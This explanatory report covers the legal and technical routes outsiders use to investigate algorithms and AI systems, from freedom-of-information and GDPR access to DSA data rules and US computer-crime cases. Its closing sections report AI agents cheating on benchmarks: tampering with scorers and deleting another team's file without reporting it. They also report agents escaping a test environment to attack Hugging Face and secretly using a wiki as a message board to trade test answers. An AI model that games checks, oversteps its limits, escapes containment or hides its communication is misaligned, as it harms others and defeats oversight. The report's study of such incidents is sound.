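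Outsiders may be unable to examine an algorithm even after its failures become notorious. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, MiDAS, had a 93 per cent error rate and wrongly denied benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer who had represented claimants told Feathers that he still did not know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. Most of what the lawyers knew came from lawsuits by people whose tax refunds the state had seized.

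Scrutiny also falls most heavily on organisations that open up. Lighthouse Reports picked Rotterdam because it was the one city that would share its model, not because the model was especially novel. Rotterdam then got bad publicity internationally, while cities that refused got none. Other public bodies may well conclude that refusing is safer.

People who have been harmed may have no reason to suspect it. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including the one that ran the sick-child model, and found that people can have difficulty recognising discrimination in an agency's decision. No complaint to the Equality Ombudsman about ethnic discrimination in agencies' decisions had led to consequences for the agencies, so anyone counting upheld complaints would have found no problem.

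Detecting and fixing a discriminatory system can take years. Of the eight Dutch systems that van Schie and colleagues list as discriminatory, seven had ended or changed by 2023, after 3 to 15 years in service, with a median of seven years. Harmful systems probably tend to run even longer, because the list omits any that nobody has caught.

Investigations that find nothing are also under-represented because they seldom attract attention. The Apple Card inquiry is an exception, mainly because the accusations behind it were well known. Someone with the power to compel access would have to test a random sample of the algorithms in use, including those nobody has complained about, to estimate how common harm is and how much of it outsiders miss.

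## Which laws let outsiders investigate, and which can stop them?

Lighthouse Reports could press Rotterdam for its welfare-fraud model because freedom-of-information law applies to the city. The same request to Accenture, the consultancy that helped build the model, would have had no legal force because the law does not cover it. Other laws that give access to records have similar gaps.

| Law | Whom it binds | Who can use it | Main obstacle |
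|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom of information | Public bodies | Usually anyone | Exemptions for trade secrets and privacy |
| Right of access under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR | Companies and public bodies that handle data on people in the EU | The person whom the data describe | It covers one person's file |
| Court disclosure | The parties to a lawsuit, and sometimes others | Litigants | It requires a viable claim, and the court may keep the material secret |
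| Compulsory powers | Organisations that a regulator supervises | The regulator | Legal challenges and secrecy |
| Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Researchers who meet set criteria | Strict vetting and refusals |

### Records from public bodies, companies and courts

A freedom-of-information request can obtain a private developer's information only if the developer has given it to a public body, and even then it may be exempt. The US Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies and exempts confidential commercial information. Lower courts used to ask whether releasing the information would cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential if the company normally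 keeps it private, at least when the government has promised to do the same. States have their own laws, and ProPublica used Florida's to obtain the COMPAS scores.

Public records laws generally cover only records that already exist. If an agency never tested its model for bias, it has no test results to release.

Under the GDPR, anyone can ask an organisation, including a private company, for the data it holds on them. If a computer alone made a decision with serious effects, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have strengthened this right. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The second case concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated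 credit check. In 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit-assessment firm had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed material to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

Investigators cannot detect a disparity between groups from one person's file, but volunteers can pool their files. In 2018 a German campaign asked people to request their Schufa records and donate them for journalists to analyze. The volunteers were not a representative sample, so the method has the same weakness as the Apple Card complaints. However, it gives investigators documents as well as personal accounts.

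A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, but in the United States a plaintiff usually needs to state a plausible claim first. Someone who suspects discrimination may need the company's data to make the claim plausible. Courts also often order both sides to keep commercially sensitive material confidential, so the documents one plaintiff obtains may not help the next.

Regulators can demand data without suing first, but companies can contest the demand. In October 2026, Meta, TikTok and X were challenging requests from Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator. X called Ofcom's request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*).

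The public may see little of what a regulator collects. The European Commission presumes that evidence from its platform investigations should not be disclosed (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). The Commission's full reasons for fining X in December 2025 became public the next month because a US House of Representatives committee obtained the decision under subpoena and posted it online.

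### Europe's right to platform data

Researchers used to get much of their social media data from tools that companies offered voluntarily. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later, as Boutopoulou (2026) recounts in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has partly replaced this voluntary access with a legal duty to share data.

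The duty applies to services that the Commission has designated as very large, and breaking it can cost a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine (Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*.

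None of the algorithms in the five main cases would fall under Article 40. The Act covers Apple's App Store, Amazon's shop and Microsoft's Bing, but not the Apple Card or the face-analysis products that Amazon and Microsoft sold. It does not cover hospitals, courts, banks or tax offices either. It also limits researchers to studying "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights or children.

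Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms. Under paragraph 12, a researcher applies directly to the platform for data that anyone can see on its site. Under paragraph 4, a researcher asks a national regulator to order the release of internal data. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, lists seven conditions for the second route, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security and a commitment to publish the results free of charge. The Irish regulator decides most of these requests because most of the big platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland.

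An applicant for internal data must also belong to a research organisation. Newsrooms such as ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports would therefore not qualify on their own, even though journalists produced two of the most detailed investigations in this field.

### Nearly a year without an approval

The portal for requesting internal data opened on 28 October 2025. Goanta and Iamnitchi filed a request with a colleague that day, and they describe what happened to it in *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026). They wanted to study how paid political content on TikTok had affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect through TikTok's research tool, and for internal material such as reported content and the guidelines staff use to enforce the platform's rules.

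The Irish regulator refused the team's application on 19 February 2026, finding that it failed five of the seven conditions. The team's members worked full time at two Dutch universities, but the regulator ruled that they had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The team had applied through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was only a non-binding opinion.

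Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, and now think it needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They also defend strict vetting, since the data may concern Europe's most serious vulnerabilities. Strict vetting is reasonable for private messages or moderation files, but the work of preparing such an application will exclude many capable researchers. Their own team does not seem to have been careless, since it includes a legal scholar and two of its members took part in an official pilot.

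By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests for access to Big Tech data, and none had obtained any (Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). In mid-September Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social-science institute, told a conference that regulators had still not approved any requests, according to notes by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*.

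### How X refused requests for public data

The route to public data has existed since 2023 and has produced both approvals and penalties. The first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, included €40 million for obstructing researchers. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, set out the Commission's findings:

- For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none.
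- In May 2024 it accepted 4.7 per cent of applications. Three employees assessed them part-time.
- It wrongly turned away researchers outside the EU and those without an institution.
- It steered rejected applicants towards a commercial service costing at least $5,000 a month, which offered equivalent data.
- Its terms banned scraping, meaning the automated collection of posts from its site, even by researchers who met the legal conditions.

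X seems to have been unusually restrictive. TikTok reported accepting 34 per cent of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76 per cent in the first half of 2025, while YouTube reported accepting 33 and then 61 per cent. However, those are the companies' own figures, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta were also giving researchers inadequate access (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)).

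Researchers can also go to court themselves, at least in Germany. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin non-profit, sued X over data on the German election and lost in 2025 because the court thought the case was not urgent enough for an injunction (heise online's *Data access for researchers*). It tried again before Hungary's 2026 election, giving X strict deadlines. X argued that only individuals could be researchers and that the group was an activist organisation with political aims.

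On 17 February 2026, Berlin's higher regional court rejected both arguments and ordered X to provide the data without a quota until 30 June. It treated the refusal of data as a civil wrong committed where the researchers work, so they did not have to sue in Ireland, where litigation is expensive. In *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who are among the lawyers and staff behind the case, say they believe no court had recognised such a right before. They add that other German courts do not have to follow the ruling.

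In July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply with its decision. X promised faster screening, free data and new terms that would no longer forbid eligible researchers from scraping public posts. It has six months to carry out the plan, and an outside audit will follow. The Commission acknowledges that the board of national regulators that advises it had judged the plan insufficient (European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026)). X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision, arguing among other things that the Commission read Article 40(12) too broadly (Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-120/26* (2026)).

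### What the research tools leave out

A platform can approve an application for data access and still provide poor data. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit that checked for this. The auditors used fake accounts to record everything Instagram and TikTok showed users around the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, then requested the same posts through each company's research tool.

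Instagram's tool excluded accounts with few followers, which alone left out 49.35 per cent of the posts users had seen. Between 17.7 and 23.3 per cent of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was about twice as high for political content. TikTok's tool returned only 32 of the 186 data fields the platform sends to a user's browser. The missing fields included moderation labels and signs that the platform had reduced a post's reach.

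These gaps are not random, so they matter more than their size suggests. When researchers study harmful posts, the platform has already removed many of the worst ones from their sample. The auditors could measure the gaps only because they had collected their own copy of what users saw, using fake accounts and scraping, which platforms' terms commonly forbid. X has promised to change its terms, which would help with part of the problem, but Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X could still block researchers' scrapers by technical means.

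### Can breaking a website's terms be a crime?

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40, and for years researchers there feared prosecution if they collected data against a website owner's wishes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to "exceed authorized access", and lets victims sue for certain losses. Congress was mainly concerned with hacking, but the wording could be read to mean that anyone who broke a site's terms of service had lost their authorisation. *From Clickwrap to RAP Sheet* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) describes how courts disagreed about this reading.

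In 2016 a group of academics challenged the law before starting their research. The group included Christian Sandvig, a co-author of the 2014 paper on auditing algorithms. They planned to create fictitious profiles on recruiting websites to test whether the sites' algorithms treated the profiles differently by race or sex. Fictitious résumés had been an accepted way to test employers for decades, but the online version meant giving false information to sites whose terms prohibited it.

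In March 2020, Judge John Bates held in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a consumer website's terms of service was not by itself a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Such terms are long, complex and often revised, and many users never see them, so Bates thought it unreasonable to attach criminal penalties to them (Schneier on Security's *Clarifying the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2020)). Since the planned research was lawful under this reading, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected the research.

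Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA* counts the ruling as a win for the researchers despite the dismissal. The win was limited because courts outside Washington, D.C., do not have to follow the ruling, as the law firm ZwillGen (2020) noted, and because it left website owners free to sue people who break their terms.

The Supreme Court considered the Act the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It compared access to a gate that is either open or closed to a user, so someone who is allowed into part of a computer system does not commit this crime by using it for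 a forbidden reason. The majority warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges merely because someone had broken a website's terms. One of its examples was creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites, which is almost exactly what the *Sandvig* researchers had planned. It also told them not to prosecute good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for, investigating or correcting security flaws. A test for racial bias does not obviously fit that definition, so bias researchers have to rely mainly on the instruction about website terms.

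### What remains uncertain

A researcher in the United States who uses fake profiles on an ordinary website now has little reason to fear federal prosecution. Several other risks remain:

- In a footnote to *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court left open whether only a technical barrier, such as a password, can close a gate, or whether a written ban can do so too.
- Ignoring a warning may change the legal position. In 2016 the federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, held that a company had broken the Act by continuing to collect Facebook users' data after a cease-and-desist letter. In 2022 the same court thought that scraping pages open to everyone probably did not break it, but that reasoning does not cover pages behind a login.
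- The Justice Department can withdraw its policy at any time. The policy does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws, or companies that sue.
- Contract law still applies. The 2022 appeal decision favoured hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, but a lower court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.
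- A platform can close a researcher's account without going to court at all.

It is unclear when a platform's terms of service apply. In January 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Meta's terms did not stop a data company from scraping public pages while logged out. But many of the most useful tests require logging in, because the researcher needs to see what the platform recommends or advertises to a particular kind of user.

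### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook closed accounts linked to New York University's Ad Observatory. Its researchers, Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, had built Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the political advertisements users saw on Facebook and the platform's explanation of why they were seeing each one. Thousands of volunteers installed it. Facebook's public archive did not show how advertisers had targeted people, and the researchers found political advertisements missing from it.

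Facebook told the researchers to stop collecting data through their extension in October 2020, and disabled their accounts in August 2021. It argued that the extension scraped data in breach of its terms and collected information about people who had not installed it and could not have consented. Facebook had reason to be careful after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which an academic's quiz app gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of them friends of the app's users. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to protect users' privacy better. Facebook cited this order when it disabled the researchers' accounts.

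The researchers replied that the people who had not consented were advertisers, whose names and messages were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and was satisfied that it respected users' privacy. Facebook soon conceded that the order had not required it to close the accounts. Two days after the closures, a senior Federal Trade Commission official noted this concession in a letter to Facebook and added that the order did not bar the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

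That refuted the claim that Facebook had no choice, but the privacy concern remained. A platform cannot easily tell a safe research tool from an unsafe one, and volunteers sometimes capture other people's data. An outside code review seems a better response than a ban, because it tests whether a tool is safe. Mozilla's review did not help the researchers here, though, because Facebook was free to ignore it.

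### X and the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused it of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers. X also alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used another organisation's login to reach data that X had supplied to Brandwatch, a social-media analysis firm.

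Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Kolodny, in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). X wanted compensation for lost advertising, but advertisers had left because of what CCDH published, not because it had collected posts automatically. The computer-fraud claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technological harm that the Act covers. California law also helped CCDH, because it allows early dismissal of weak lawsuits aimed at public debate. X appealed the decision.

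The judge did not rule that researchers may scrape X. A company might have a stronger case if it sought damages for the scraping itself, such as the cost of the load on its servers. Since November 2024, X's terms have also set damages in advance, at $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond the permitted volume. No court seems to have applied this term to a non-profit researcher.

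Even a successful defense can also be expensive. X sued another watchdog, Media Matters, after it reported that advertisements were appearing beside extremist posts. Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the litigation. In December 2025 a US appeals court let X continue its cases in Ireland and Singapore, ruling that the group had waited too long to try to block them (Bloomberg Law's *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters* (2025)). Most research groups could not afford to defend themselves in three countries.

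### Privacy law as a reason to refuse

Privacy law can stop outsiders even when the organisation holding the data is willing to help. US health-privacy rules allow a hospital to share records for research under certain conditions but don't require it to, so a cautious hospital can decline. In the EU, the GDPR makes anyone who collects other people's data responsible for protecting it. Exceptions for research and journalism differ between countries.

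People's privacy does need protecting. The COMPAS data that ProPublica released, for example, included names. But an organisation can also cite privacy when it mainly wants to avoid embarrassment, and outsiders who cannot see the data will struggle to tell which it is. Platforms' objections to sharing public posts are particularly weak when they sell the same posts. Organisations can often protect sensitive records without turning researchers away, by letting them work in a secure room, giving them a synthetic dataset or having an independent body run their tests.

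### How far can a developer keep its method secret?

Trade secrecy protects a developer from having to reveal its method, but it does not stop outsiders from working the method out. Under US federal law, reverse engineering is not an improper way to learn a trade secret, so Rudin and colleagues could lawfully estimate how COMPAS uses age by studying published scores. A defendant awaiting sentencing needs more than an estimate. *State v. Loomis*, the 2016 Wisconsin challenge to COMPAS, is the leading case on what a defendant can demand.

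Police arrested Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the score's accuracy because its weights were secret. He also objected that the score considered his sex and relied on data about groups instead of about him.

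The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that the score came from public records and Loomis's own answers, so he could check that information for errors. It accepted the score's use of sex because men and women reoffend at different rates. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

Besides requiring the warnings, the court restricted how judges may use the score. They may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. But the court did not make Northpointe disclose the weights, even confidentially to Loomis's lawyers. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Her colleagues had refused Northpointe's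 request to file a brief explaining COMPAS.

The ruling's weak point is that it treats checking the inputs as enough. Loomis could confirm his arrest record, but he could not find out whether the program gave it too much weight. Even with the weights, he would have needed records like those ProPublica collected to learn how often the score was wrong for people like him. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2017, so the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts.

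Other courts have been less protective of secrecy. Houston's school district could dismiss teachers over performance scores calculated by the software company SAS. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial because they could not verify their scores. He thought SAS could keep its secrets, and that the remedy was for the district to stop basing dismissals on the scores. The district later settled.

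In 2021, by contrast, a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of TrueAllele to show its source code to a murder defendant's experts, who had to keep it confidential. Prosecutors had used the program to link the defendant to DNA. Such an order lets a defendant look for errors without giving the code to competitors, but researchers outside the case cannot check what the experts see.

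## What can outsiders learn about frontier models without the developer's help?

Anyone with an account can question a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. ProPublica never had that much access to COMPAS, but COMPAS made one kind of prediction, and public records showed whether it came true. A chatbot can do tasks as different as writing code, discussing a divorce and editing a photograph, and usually no public record shows what happened as a result.

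Most of the routes that worked in the older cases still exist, but each gives only part of the picture.

| Route | What outsiders can get | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers to any prompts they can pay for | How often real users meet the same failure |
| Outputs posted in public | Large samples of what the model did for real users | Everything it did in private |
| Users' own chat logs | Whole conversations, with their context | People who do not share theirs |
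| Court filings | Logs and internal documents | Whatever the court keeps secret |
| Deployers' records | Outputs and later outcomes at one organisation | Other organisations, and records nobody kept |
| Public-records requests | How officials use a model | The developer's own files |
| Downloadable weights | White-box access to a version that stays the same | Models the developer keeps closed |

### Why a chatbot is harder to test than a score

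Buolamwini and Gebru knew the right answer for every photograph in Gender Shades, but a conversation with an AI model about a failing marriage has no agreed right answer. An outsider has to define a bad answer, then have people or another AI model apply that definition to thousands of outputs. Two careful teams can use different definitions and report very different failure rates for the same product.

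The product can also change during the test. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It admitted that its checks before release had not specifically measured flattery, so users found a fault that the developer's tests missed. But anyone who started a careful study that week would have lost access to the model before finishing. Developers often let paying programmers keep using a dated version, but the version in the consumer app may behave differently.

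Outsiders can learn least about how models affect people. The hospital researchers could look up each patient's later illnesses, but the effects of chatbots are spread across the private lives of millions of people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. Outsiders could not have produced this estimate and cannot check it, because only the developer can count the conversations.

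### Counting the images that Grok posted

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X. Users can ask it to alter a picture, and it posts the result as a reply. Around the end of 2025, users began asking it in huge numbers to undress women and children in real photographs. Because Grok replied in public, outsiders could count the results without sending it any requests themselves.

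At least three outside groups studied Grok's sexualized images without the developer's help. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) reported the first results, for the European non-profit AI Forensics. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) included the New York Times's own estimate and one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which X had sued in 2023.

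| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of the images | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in fluid meant to look sexual |
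| Share of images | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Times got its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. One AI model identified images containing women, another classified those images as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection by eye. Applying the 41 per cent share to 4.4 million images gives an estimate of 1.8 million sexual images of women.

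CCDH drew a random sample from about 4.6 million images, so each sampled image represented about 231. It classified 12,995 of the sampled images as sexualised, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Multiplying by 231 gives an estimate of about 3.0 million. The same calculation for the 101 sexualised images of children gives more than 23,000. Sampling error alone could shift the first estimate by only about 30,000 in either direction. The second is based on far fewer images, so its range is relatively wider, from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

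Misclassification is a bigger worry than sampling error, especially for the rarer images. If a program mistook one adult in 200 for a child, it would wrongly flag 100 people in a sample of 20,000 adults, about as many children as CCDH found. Someone therefore has to check the flagged images. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to estimate ages, and it classified 2 per cent of the people depicted as 18 or under. He then reviewed that group himself and found 30 images of young women or girls in minimal clothing.

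The three estimates are closer than they look from the headline figures. In Bouchaud's sample, 81 per cent of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which reduces the 53 per cent figure to about 43 per cent for women alone, close to the Times's 41 per cent. CCDH also counted men and children, and its sample ran further into January.

None of the three measured consent. CCDH cautioned that it had not analysed the original photographs or the prompts, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its total must therefore include some adults who asked for pictures of themselves, though they were probably a small minority. Bouchaud found that 97.5 per cent of replies calling on Grok were to another person's post, but that figure covers all requests, not only those for images.

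X and xAI did not respond to the Times. An X spokesperson had earlier said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (TechSpot). X limited image requests to paying users on 8 January and later blocked requests to Grok's public account for images of real people in revealing clothing. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

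The Times and CCDH published their totals after several governments had already opened investigations. The totals showed the scale of the scandal, which individual complaints could not. But counting images this way works only for a chatbot that posts in public. Grok's own app and website continued to produce sexual images in private, and nobody outside the company could count those.

Even public posts can be hard to get. In June 2025 the Berlin non-profit AlgorithmWatch asked X for data under Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act, to help it detect accounts promoting "nudify" apps. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X refused, in wording it had used to reject many other requests, and did not answer the group's complaint. The same project got app store data from Apple and Google with little difficulty.

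### How often do AI agents cheat?

Outsiders who cannot see what a model does for its users can still give it tasks and observe the results. On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests on frontier models. One test measures how often AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) tests each model on 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the program that scores it, reaches the goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished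 without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be chance. Neighbouring models are harder to separate, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. The figures come from 25 scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so they do not mean that Grok 4.7 cheats on half of its users' tasks. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

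The test handles the problem of open-ended outputs by using tasks in which cheating leaves a trace, such as a deleted file. It cannot show why the agent cheated. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has seen similar behaviour in its own tests, uses the word "cheating" "without necessarily implying deceptive intent" (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

Like NIST, Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them. Outsiders can therefore download the results but cannot rerun the test, so they have to trust the company. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia. It has not obviously favoured Nvidia so far. In another of its tests, which hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, attackers given 15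 attempts succeeded against an Nvidia model 94.3 per cent of the time.

### What chat logs have shown in court

Chat logs are the closest equivalent to the files that Dutch parents brought to their lawyers. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. After his death, they had found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone, totaling more than 3,000 pages. Their complaint quotes replies that discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical help with his suicide plans.

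The complaint also states that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as the boy did, and that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence. If those figures are right, the company could have noticed the danger but let the conversations continue. No test through the public interface could have shown this, because a tester cannot easily imitate months of a real person's conversations or see what the company's software flags.

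OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said the complaint quoted the chats selectively, that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot judge how fair the quotations are.

A single chat log can prove more than a single complaint about the Apple Card could, because a reply can be shown to be dangerous without comparing it with what the chatbot told other users. One log is not enough to establish how common such replies are, or what would have happened without them. A family may also not have the log. In December 2025, the estate of a Connecticut woman sued OpenAI. Her son had killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the estate said that the company had declined to hand over his full chat history.

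Logs shared by volunteers provide more conversations but not a representative sample. For the WildChat dataset, published in 2024, researchers offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million. People who accept such an offer probably differ from people who confide in a chatbot.

The nearest thing to a representative sample of chatbot conversations came out of a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for training on their articles, and in November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to give them 20 million ChatGPT conversations, chosen at random and stripped of identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case and that handing them over would invade users' privacy, but a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Researchers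 could learn a lot about harmful replies from such a sample, but the court's confidentiality rules restrict its use to the lawsuit.

### Records held by hospitals and public offices

A hospital that uses a frontier model knows both what the model produced and what happened to the patient, so it could in principle repeat the health-score study if it keeps the evidence. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported on a transcription tool for doctors' appointments, sold by Nabla and built on OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. Researchers had found that Whisper sometimes adds sentences nobody spoke. Nabla's tool erased the original recording, for what the company called data safety reasons, so nobody could later check the transcript against it.

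Outsiders can use public-records requests to obtain officials' chatbot conversations, much as they did to obtain COMPAS scores. In 2025 New Scientist obtained the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, and a reporter in Washington state obtained thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from the cities of Everett and Bellingham. These records showed what officials asked and how they used the answers, but showed little about the model itself.

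### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights. Outsiders can then run these models on their own computers, as Lighthouse Reports did with Rotterdam's model. They don't need an account that the developer could close, and the version they test won't change.

The security company CrowdStrike used this freedom in 2025 to test DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. As with the fictitious résumés, it varied irrelevant details in its requests for code, such as who the code was for. It ran each of 6,050 prompts five times. The model wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when the prompt contained none of these details, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet.

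CrowdStrike could not tell why the model did this, but thought it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. It did not claim that anyone had intended it. An outsider with the weights can look for the cause inside the model, but still lacks the training data and the developer's reasons. Outsiders cannot examine the strongest GPT, Claude and Gemini models this way, because their developers do not release the weights.

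### Traces of models that outsiders never see

AI companies also run models internally, often before release. Customers cannot query these models, so they have no logs to share. In 2026, however, outsiders twice learned about internal agents from traces the agents had left on other people's websites.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI confirmed its part five days later. Hugging Face had its own records and did not need OpenAI's permission to publish.

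A volunteer group called the Nightingale collective made the other discovery. It noticed that AI agents had been using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki about programming, as a private message board for about two months (Fortune (2026)). The agents, which the researchers believe were OpenAI's, had made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, and nobody noticed until late August (Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). They were trading answers to a timed test. OpenAI said it was investigating (Bonifacic (2026), *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*). Other volunteers then began searching and found more sites within a week (Axios (2026), *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*).

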